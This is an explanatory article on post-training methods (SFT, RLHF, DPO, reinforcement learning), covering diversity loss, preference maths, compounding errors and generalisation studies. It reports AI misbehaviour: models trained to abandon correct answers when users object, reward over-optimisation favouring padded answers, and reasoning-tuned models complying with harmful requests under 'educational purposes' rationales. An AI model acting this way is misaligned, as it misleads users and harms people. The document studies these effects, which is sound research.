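A model that concentrates its probability on fewer answers will also repeat itself more. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with RLHF in LLaMA models with 7 billion weights, on summaries and general instructions. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the responses differed in wording and meaning, and how much they contradicted one another. To measure differences in meaning, they turned each response into a vector and subtracted the average cosine similarity between pairs from 1.

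Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF produced much less varied responses to the same prompt than SFT did. Responses to different prompts also became more alike on some of the measures, but the change was smaller. The study compared RLHF with SFT, so its results don't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

Many people nevertheless blamed the narrowing on RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned this. Its authors knew of no strong argument that RLHF should narrow a model's answers more than other fine-tuning does.

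Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, were able to include the base model because the developers of Olmo 3 released a version from every stage of training. They tested models with 7 billion weights on 15 tasks. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows how much the variety of meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

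| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

In both of the first two rows, SFT accounts for most of the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the rows to the data. Two models generated the reasoning examples for Think, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the number of sources alone. Instruct's SFT also started from the Think SFT model, and it restored some of the variety that Think had lost.

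The result doesn't contradict Kirk and colleagues' finding, since preference training removed a good deal of variety from Instruct, which had more left to lose. The two studies also used different reinforcement learning methods. Kirk and colleagues used a reward model and a KL penalty, whereas Olmo 3's developers relied mainly on verifiable rewards and used no KL penalty. RL-Zero's variety came with lower accuracy, as its versions solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

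Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the decline remained on one programming test, about 60% on mathematics and 83% on instructions with explicit requirements. In fiction, where there is no correct answer, the post-trained models' stories beat the base model's more than 97% of the time, but 16 stories on the same prompt amounted to about 2.6 distinct ones instead of 6.9. The vocabulary of Think's stories became more varied as their content became more alike, so a user might not notice the repetition. Variety also fell by 78% on prompts about contested values, though the measure can't show which points of view disappeared.

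### Checking an answer against other samples

Variety among a model's answers helps detect errors. Gekhman and colleagues used it to sort their questions, and a user can do something similar by asking a question several times and taking the most common answer. This works if the model's mistakes differ from one another while its correct answers agree.

Post-training reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and taking the most common one. On school mathematics, voting among 16 answers improved the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24%, but Olmo 3 Think's by only 0.4%. Think had little room to improve, since it was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. One, trained only with reinforcement learning, gained 15% from voting. The other, Think with its written reasoning switched off, gained 7% and had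 half as much variety among its correct answers.

Voting made every model less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Sixteen answers can all repeat the same misconception, so agreement is a poor guide to whether a model knows something.

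## Why are demonstrations not enough to capture preferences?

A model that repeats a popular misconception may be imitating people accurately. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A good assistant should be able to explain the misconception but shouldn't state it as true in half of its answers. SFT on demonstrations with the same split would teach it to state the misconception as true half the time, because the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mix of answers in its data.

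### Copying good and bad answers alike

Suppose contractors write many demonstrations for one kind of request, and 70% of their answers are careful and 30% sloppy. If a model gives a careful answer with probability q, its average loss on this choice is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7. With enough data, SFT therefore produces a model that is careful 70% of the time. A model that was careful 95% of the time would have a higher loss (0.93 instead of 0.61), even though most users would prefer it.

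Developers can partly correct for this by sampling only the most likely tokens, but that helps only when the good answers are also the common ones. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) add in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that such sampling can make a model repeat itself.

The training loss doesn't distinguish important errors from trivial ones, so it may penalize a wrong date no more heavily than an unusual synonym. A demonstration doesn't show which alternatives would be harmless and which would be serious mistakes.

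### What a comparison adds

Now suppose judges compare careful answers with sloppy ones and prefer the careful answer 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 0.9 = σ(r_c − r_s), where r_c and r_s are the rewards for careful and sloppy answers. The gap between them is then

r_c − r_s = log(0.9 / 0.1) = log 9 ≈ 2.2

RLHF looks for the model with the highest average reward after subtracting β times the KL divergence from the SFT model. In this example, it maximises

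q r_c + (1 − q) r_s − β [q log(q / 0.7) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / 0.3)]

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q / (1 − q) = (0.7 / 0.3) · exp((r_c − r_s) / β)

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 7/3 × 9 = 21. The best model gives 21 careful answers for every sloppy one, so it is careful about 95% of the time. A stronger penalty of β = 2 keeps it closer to the demonstrations, and it is careful 87.5% of the time.

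The same calculation works for any number of possible responses. For a prompt x and response y, the optimum is

p*(y | x) = p_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning is one way to approach this optimum. Rafailov and colleagues found a simpler one by solving the formula for the reward:

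r(x, y) = β log [p*(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on comparisons between a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, with the loss

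L_DPO = −log σ(β log [p(y_w | x) / p_SFT(y_w | x)] − β log [p(y_l | x) / p_SFT(y_l | x)])

This is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Unlike in RLHF, the model doesn't have to generate new responses during training.

In the example, careful answers are 1.36 times as likely at the optimum as before (0.955 / 0.7), and sloppy ones are 0.15 times as likely (0.045 / 0.3). The logarithms of these ratios are 0.31 and −1.89, which differ by 2.2, or log 9, so DPO has the same optimum as RLHF.

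Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that is larger when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. At the start, every pair has a weight of 0.5. At the optimum, the 90% of pairs that favour the careful answer have a weight of 0.1 each and the other 10% have a weight of 0.9, so the updates from the two groups cancel out. If the judges always chose the careful answer, the updates would not cancel out, and the loss would keep falling as the probability of a sloppy answer approached zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weights could make the model's output degenerate.

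### Do mistakes build up in long answers?

Another concern about SFT is teacher forcing, which trains the model to predict each token from correct earlier tokens. When the model answers a user, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. For example, a model that has wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania may go on to explain why the government sits there, which is unlike anything in the demonstrations.

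Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for machines that learn to act from demonstrations, such as programs that play video games. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets. The total cost J then satisfies

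J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

One factor of T arises because the learner can make its first mistake at any of the T steps. A mistake can also put the learner in an unfamiliar situation, where it may incur the maximum loss at every remaining step, and this adds the other factor.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example of sequence prediction in which the number of mistakes does grow this way. With an error rate of 0.1%, their formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

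This is a worst case, however. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T if the demonstrator could recover from a mistake within a few steps and the learner rarely makes mistakes in the situations it gets into by itself. Their method, DAgger, trains the learner on those situations by letting it act, asking the demonstrator what it should have done at each step, and adding the answers to the data. RLHF has a similar advantage, because judges see responses the model wrote.

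The bound also takes ε as given and does not account for how quickly more data would reduce it. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that in Ross and Bagnell's own worst-case example, a learner needs only one demonstration to match the demonstrator.

There is a more direct reply for SFT, because its loss covers the whole response. Suppose the demonstrator always gives the same response to a prompt, and the model writes that exact response with probability p. The total loss on the response is L = −log p. Since 1 − p is never greater than −log p,

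P(the model departs from the response at any point) ≤ L

If the whole response earns a score between 0 and R, the model's average score is at most R × L below the demonstrator's, where L is the total loss. For a given L, this limit doesn't depend on the number of tokens. With a total loss of 0.05, the model departs from the demonstration at most 5% of the time, whether the response has 20 tokens or 2,000.

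This argument has conditions of its own:

- **The total loss must stay small as responses get longer.** A loss of just 0.001 per token adds up to 2 over 2,000 tokens, and the limit is then useless. To avoid this, the model must be able to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, and there must be enough demonstrations for what it has to learn.
- **The score must be for the response as a whole.** If every token has its own cost, R grows with the length, and so does the possible loss.
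- **The demonstrator must be consistent.** When several responses are possible, the limit becomes R × √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of the model's distribution over whole responses from the demonstrators'. This falls more slowly as the model improves.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows why the first condition matters. In its setting, the right choice at one step can be unrelated to the right choice at another, so a longer task gives the learner more to learn. The loss can then grow with the square of the task's length, and in the worst case, letting the learner question the demonstrator doesn't help. A language model uses the same weights for every token, so what it learns from one part of a response can help with the rest. SFT therefore risks compounding errors but doesn't make them inevitable.

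Even without compounding errors, imitation can at best match the demonstrators. A perfect copy of the contractors in the example would still be sloppy 30% of the time.

### What happened when people compared the two methods

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI provided early evidence that a model trained on preferences could outperform the demonstrations it learned from. They used about 123,000 Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster. They trained models to reproduce these summaries with SFT, then trained some of them further with RLHF, using about 65,000 human comparisons.

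People preferred the summaries of the RLHF model with 1.3 billion weights to those written by the original Reddit posters 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of an SFT model ten times as large only 43% of the time. On a seven-point scale, 45% of the summaries from the RLHF model with 6.7 billion weights received the top score, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit posters.

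The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, and the extra length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-weight models. After a correction for length, people still preferred that RLHF model's summaries to the authors' about 65% of the time.

The experiment also showed that likelihood can be a poor measure of quality. Given two summaries from the RLHF models, judges preferred the one with the higher likelihood under the SFT model in at most half of comparisons. Using a larger SFT model didn't reliably raise that share. The reward model's ranking matched the judges' in 62% of comparisons.

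But the comparison was not entirely fair to SFT. Its demonstrations came from Reddit users, while RLHF also used thousands of hours of work by trained judges. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to collect a similar number of high-quality demonstrations as a baseline. Some of RLHF's advantage may therefore have come from the extra human effort rather than from the use of preference data.

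Rafailov and colleagues later had human judges compare methods on the same task. DPO's summaries won 58% of comparisons with those of an RLHF model. SFT's won 43%, which put SFT behind the RLHF model, but not by much. InstructGPT's raters also preferred RLHF to SFT on general instructions.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, gives a practical reason for preferring comparisons. Many of the team at first preferred written demonstrations. They found that annotators differed greatly in how they wrote, and that an SFT model learned from the poor answers along with the good ones and was limited by the skill of the best writers. The team thought that annotators were more consistent when choosing between two answers, and could recognise a better answer than they would have written. The team based this judgement on experience rather than a controlled test.

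### Scores after each stage

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports results after each stage of a more recent recipe. Meta's Llama 3.1 base models were tuned with SFT, then DPO, and finally RL with verifiable rewards. The table shows scores for the version with 405 billion weights.

| Test | SFT | DPO | RL with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, corrected for length) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
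| IFEval (explicit requirements) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

Almost all of DPO's gain came from AlpacaEval. The average of the other nine tests rose only from 82.7 to 82.9, while the scores for harder mathematics and safety fell. This is roughly what we would expect if SFT had already brought out most of the model's abilities and DPO mainly changed which of its possible answers the model gave. AlpacaEval measures a model judge's preferences, so it is also the test closest to what DPO trains for, and the judge's bias toward certain styles may have contributed to the rise. The mathematics score recovered once the model trained on problems with checkable answers.

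### Can better demonstrations do the same job?

A developer can also teach a model preferences by choosing which demonstrations to train it on. If the developer in the example removed every sloppy answer, SFT would produce a model that was always careful. But someone would have to identify the sloppy answers, which again requires judgements of quality.

Comparisons can supply those judgements without a new training objective. Suppose the developer draws two answers from the SFT model, asks the judges to pick one, and tunes the model on the chosen answers as new demonstrations. Both answers are careful 49% of the time. In another 42% of cases only one is careful, and the judges pick it 90% of the time. The share of careful answers among the new demonstrations is therefore 49% + 38% = 87%. Repeating the process with the new model raises the share to 96%, about the same as DPO's optimum with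 β = 1.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people wrote comments on 100 summaries, a model used the comments to produce improved versions, and the researchers tuned GPT-3 on the best of these. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model tuned on the original summaries. In a direct comparison between the two models, evaluators preferred the one tuned on improved summaries 57% of the time. The improvement is modest, given a margin of error of about 5 points on each figure, but the training itself was ordinary SFT.

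Selection doesn't always help, though. When Rafailov and colleagues tuned their summarisation model on only the preferred response from each pair, the model did not improve significantly. The preferred response may still be poor, and SFT on it does not use what was wrong with the rejected one. Selection also works only if the model or its demonstrators sometimes produce a good answer.

### When the reward is wrong

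Preference training has faults that SFT lacks, because a reward model is only an estimate of what judges want. Suppose the SFT model in the example also writes a heavily padded answer once in 1,000 times. The judges have never seen such an answer, and the reward model wrongly scores it 5 points above a careful one. The formula for the optimum then gives these shares:

| β | Careful | Sloppy | Padded |
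|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 79% | 4% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0% | 97% |

With a weak penalty, the model gives almost only padded answers. This is over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising after the answers have started to get worse.

Stiennon and colleagues trained several versions of their summarisation model against an early reward model, with penalties of different strengths. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, people liked them less even though the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, higher rewards went with worse summaries. Their later reward model still had a bias towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

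### How flattery can spread through comparisons

Comparisons can also reward unintended habits. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a form of flattery in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study answered correctly. They then tried 11 user objections to these answers, such as telling the model to admit its mistake, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

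Olmo 3 was trained in the same three stages as Tülu 3. The version with 7 billion weights gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through reinforcement learning. Yet the DPO data contained no examples of a model giving in. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually asking for missing information.

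The main cause was the choice of models that wrote the responses. For nearly half the pairs, Olmo 3's developers took the preferred response from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, assuming the larger model's answers would be better. The larger model also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. In this set-up, DPO's implied reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the larger model's probability of writing a response to the smaller model's. Training can therefore reinforce any habit that is more common in the larger model, whether or not it improves the answers.

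To test this, Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones. The tuned model then gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% with the original labels. They also trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the rates at which the two models in each pair gave in accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the results (R² = 0.76).

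SFT on the preferred responses alone raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. It was safer in this case because it doesn't amplify the difference between two sources. Six other methods that train on both preferred and rejected responses raised the rate at least as much as DPO did.

DPO doesn't always have this effect. In the official Tülu 3 model with 8 billion weights, the rate fell slightly after DPO. Its training pairs contained responses from a range of models, which a GPT model had judged. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled from its level after SFT. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build such datasets, Song (2026) similarly argues that research has concentrated on training objectives and paid too little attention to how the data shape what a model learns.

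This kind of fault is hard to remove by inspecting the data. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 pairs with a method that had worked for other unwanted behaviours, but the model still gave in almost as often as before. The behaviour seems to come from small differences spread across the whole dataset, so a developer reading the pairs one by one would probably find nothing wrong.

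## Does imitation generalise worse than reinforcement learning?

Many people also think SFT teaches too narrowly, preparing a model only for prompts like those it trained on, while what a model learns through reinforcement learning carries over to out-of-distribution prompts (those unlike the training examples). *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the best-known evidence for this view, and its title became the view's slogan.

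### A card game and a walk through the city

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that reads text and images, on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In the first task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second task, the model had to follow written directions through city streets, giving its moves as compass points (such as "north") in training and as turns (such as "left") in the test. The prompt stated the rules each time.

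Both methods started from the same SFT model and used the same amount of compute. The table shows accuracy under the new rules, which for navigation is the share of individual moves that were correct.

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
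| Navigation, with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning helped every time, but by only 3 to 11 points. Most of the decline from SFT was in navigation, where the starting model could already use "left" and "right" quite well and lost this ability. The experiment therefore tests both whether training teaches a model something that transfers to new problems and whether the model keeps what it could do before.

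Chu and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the rules the same, which is a cleaner test of transfer. After training on routes in New York, the model's success rate in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with SFT. After training on black cards, its success rate on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with SFT. But in the image version of the card game, SFT did worse than reinforcement learning even under the training rule, and ten more runs with other settings didn't fix this, so its poor result on red cards is partly a failure to learn the task.

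The gains from reinforcement learning also depended on the set-up. In the text card game, a program checked each answer and the model could try again. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy under the new rule by 0.5 percentage points with one check and by 6 with ten checks. It could not restore performance under new rules when it started from a model that had gone through too much SFT.

### Did the model ignore the new rule?

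In Chu and colleagues' training data, the rule never changed, so a model could ignore it and still get every answer right. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this explains the failure, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right" in training, but the test prompt renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4.

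After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the old commands and none with the new ones. When the prompt kept the new commands but answers were scored by the old ones, it got 93%. It could still solve the puzzles but was answering with the old commands. Llama 3.1 did the same in both the puzzles and the card game. Qwen was an exception in the card game, where it scored 23% to 25% when face cards were worth 5 or 7, and only 1% when the scoring kept the old values.

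The researchers tried two changes to the demonstrations. One varied the rules from example to example, for instance by using random words as commands. The other added written reasoning before each answer. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban, old commands | Sokoban, random symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
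| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied rules | 91% | 84% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, with reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, both changes | 100% | 100% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

Varying the rules solved the problem of renamed commands, but it hardly helped with Chu and colleagues' own change to the card values. That change also introduced face cards worth more than 10, which the training data didn't contain. It was the written reasoning that helped with this change.

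With both changes, SFT beat reinforcement learning in every column, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The reinforcement learning baseline was sometimes poor. Llama, for example, reached only 43% on the Sokoban puzzles it had trained on. The reasoning also came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, so SFT may have passed on what reinforcement learning had already found.

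General instruction tuning suffers less from the problem of a fixed prompt. The FLAN and T0 datasets contain many tasks with different instructions, so a model that ignored them would often give the wrong kind of answer. SFT on one narrow task is closer to the Sokoban experiment. This could be one reason the Qwen model that O'Neill and colleagues tuned on customer-support data became worse at following other instructions.

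### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions, either with SFT on another model's worked solutions or with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 60% to 85% with SFT and to 88% with reinforcement learning. On IFEval, the test of explicit requirements, the model's score fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after SFT but rose slightly to 70.0% after reinforcement learning.

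*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) attributes the difference to how far each method moves the model. A new task usually has many good solutions, and the paper argues that reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence. SFT moves the model towards whatever solution the demonstrations contain, even if it is far from the original model.

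The simplest version of their argument draws answers from a model p and keeps only the correct ones. The distribution of the remaining answers is

q(y) = p(y) / P(correct) for each correct answer y

Keeping only the correct answers from the original model p, in their original proportions, gives the distribution q with the smallest divergence KL(q ‖ p) of all those that contain only correct answers. Suppose a model solves a problem with method A 40% of the time and method B 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Keeping the correct answers gives 80% A and 20% B, with a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. SFT on demonstrations that all use method B would give 100% B, with a divergence of log 10, or 2.30. Both tuned models are always right, but the second model's divergence is more than three times as large. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning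 with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the closest correct solution the model can represent.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings. Reinforcement learning left scores on six other tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them as the model improved on the new task. The KL divergence between the original and tuned models, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicted much of the forgetting (R² = 0.71).

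The fit was closer (R² = 0.96) in a small image classifier, where the researchers could train many more versions. The classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another experiment, SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than the reinforcement learning had. The outputs a model learns to produce therefore seem to affect forgetting more than the training method does.

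Reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model mainly because it trains on the model's own responses, known as on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning still caused little forgetting when they stopped penalising wrong answers. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their experiments.

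Chen and colleagues also trained models directly on instructions like those in IFEval. The table shows the gain on IFEval and the average loss on other tests, in percentage points. The demonstrations for SFT came from a larger Llama model.

| Model | Training | Gain on IFEval | Loss on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 18.4 | 3.4 |
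| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 17.0 | 0.2 |

SFT taught the new skill better but reduced performance on other tasks more, especially in Llama. Most of this loss is avoidable. When Chen and colleagues had a Qwen model write new answers before each pass through the data and tuned it on the correct ones, it learned about as much as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. Collecting answers only once, from the original model, was not enough. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method in which the model keeps its own correct solutions and rewrites the others with the help of a reference answer.

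The link between KL divergence and forgetting is less certain than the benefit of on-policy data. Chen and colleagues found that the link did not always hold in their experiments, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence would damage old abilities. Staying close to the starting model is also not always desirable. Both groups started from models that could already follow instructions, whereas the first instruction tuning of a base model is meant to change how it responds.

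### Does longer training help?

Some of the apparent forgetting may come from stopping SFT too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned the base model that Huan and colleagues had used on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, they saw the same pattern of much better mathematics but lower scores on IFEval. Over eight passes, scores on other subjects and on instruction following first fell, then recovered and ended above the base model's.

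The responses grew very long during the dip and shortened as scores recovered. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model first copies the length of the demonstrations and only later learns to use the reasoning. Smaller models recovered less, and the one with 1.7 billion weights improved little or got worse.

The content of the demonstrations mattered as much as the length of training. The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter model. GPQA tests graduate-level science.

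| Training data | MATH500 | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on the arithmetic game raised the science score by 9 points, even though the game contains no science. This is good evidence that imitation can teach something transferable, perhaps the habit of checking a result and trying another approach. The poorly written solutions lowered all three scores, so a researcher who used only those would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise.

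Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with reinforcement learning using the same questions and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while results on general abilities were mixed. They don't conclude that SFT is better overall, because the methods used different amounts of compute and reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings.

### Giving SFT as many answers as reinforcement learning

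Even on the same questions, the two methods can train on very different amounts of data, because reinforcement learning samples several answers to each question while SFT often uses one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on five mathematics tests and twelve tests of general reasoning, including science, planning and Chinese-language exams.

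Reinforcement learning raised the average score in mathematics from 42.7 to 50.9 and in general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, the researchers first used one correct answer per question, taken either from the stronger Qwen3-14B or from the model they had just trained with reinforcement learning. With either source, SFT matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but reached only 34.9 to 40.1 in general reasoning.

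They then increased the SFT data in three steps:

1. About 10,000 answers, one for each question that the model had solved during reinforcement learning. Although this was less data than before, general reasoning improved.
2. 39,623 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced. This brought general reasoning close to the level of reinforcement learning.
3. The same correct answers plus 98,641 wrong ones, about 138,000 in total. This closed the gap.

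The table shows the general reasoning averages at the start and end of this process.

| Source of answers | One per question | About 138,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The best mixture contained 30% of Qwen3-14B's answers in the small dataset and 10% in the large one. It scored 44.4, which is 0.6 points higher than reinforcement learning, but this difference is small given the standard error of about 0.4 on each score. Hou and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might reverse the order. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture and reinforcement learning scored almost the same (42.6 and 42.5).

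Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers, which made up 71% of the final dataset, helped because many contain correct steps before the mistake. Filtering, the first step, helped for a different reason. Their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong provides no signal. SFT trains on such questions unless the developer removes them. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap in models that read images.

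More computing alone doesn't explain the improvement. Three passes through the 39,623 correct answers took almost as much computing as one pass through the full dataset but gave worse general reasoning. Ren and colleagues found the opposite for long solutions, where eight passes through 2,500 examples beat one pass through 20,000. Long solutions may be hard to learn in one pass.

Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets help by including rarer ways of solving a problem. They had a model sort the solutions into 138 methods, such as modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction. When they removed solutions that used the rarest methods, the tuned model used those methods in 40 correct answers on one general test, down from 108. This shows that the model picks up rare methods from its data, but it doesn't show how much those methods contribute to the overall average.

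Answer format may account for part of the original gap. Almost three-quarters of the difference between reinforcement learning and SFT on single answers from Qwen3-14B came from two closely related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. On MMLU-Pro, where each question has up to ten options, the SFT model scored 1.1%, well below guessing. It probably often failed to give its choice in a form the scoring software could read.

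The most important limit is that SFT matched reinforcement learning only when it was trained on answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning on the same questions. With the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B alone, it stayed 7 points behind. The result shows that SFT can learn what reinforcement learning has found, given enough examples, but not that SFT could have reached the same level by itself or that a developer could skip reinforcement learning.

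### How far does this apply to instructions and values?

Nearly all these experiments use tasks whose answers a program can check. Most test instruction following only as an existing ability that training on another subject might damage. Chen and colleagues did train on instruction following, but IFEval doesn't measure whether the model recognises a user's unstated wishes.

The advantages of reinforcement learning may also be smaller when there is no reliable way to check answers. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof assumes that every answer is either right or wrong and that the reward shows which. For a quality such as honesty or tact, developers usually rely on a reward model, and training can spread the reward model's mistakes to new situations. On-policy data would still help preserve old abilities, but it can't correct a faulty reward.

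These studies contain little evidence about values. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, but their main results average those scores with scores for mathematics and general knowledge. Ren and colleagues tested safety separately and found that their models complied with harmful requests more often after training on mathematics with long reasoning. Phrases that justified complying, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests, compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6.3% in the base model. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for ways past obstacles and treated its own refusal as an obstacle. If so, the habit that improved its science scores also led it to comply with requests it should have declined.

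## Can the step be skipped?

Reinforcement learning usually damages a model's other abilities less than SFT does, so a developer might skip SFT and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this with R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read, and DeepSeek restored SFT for the successor model, R1.

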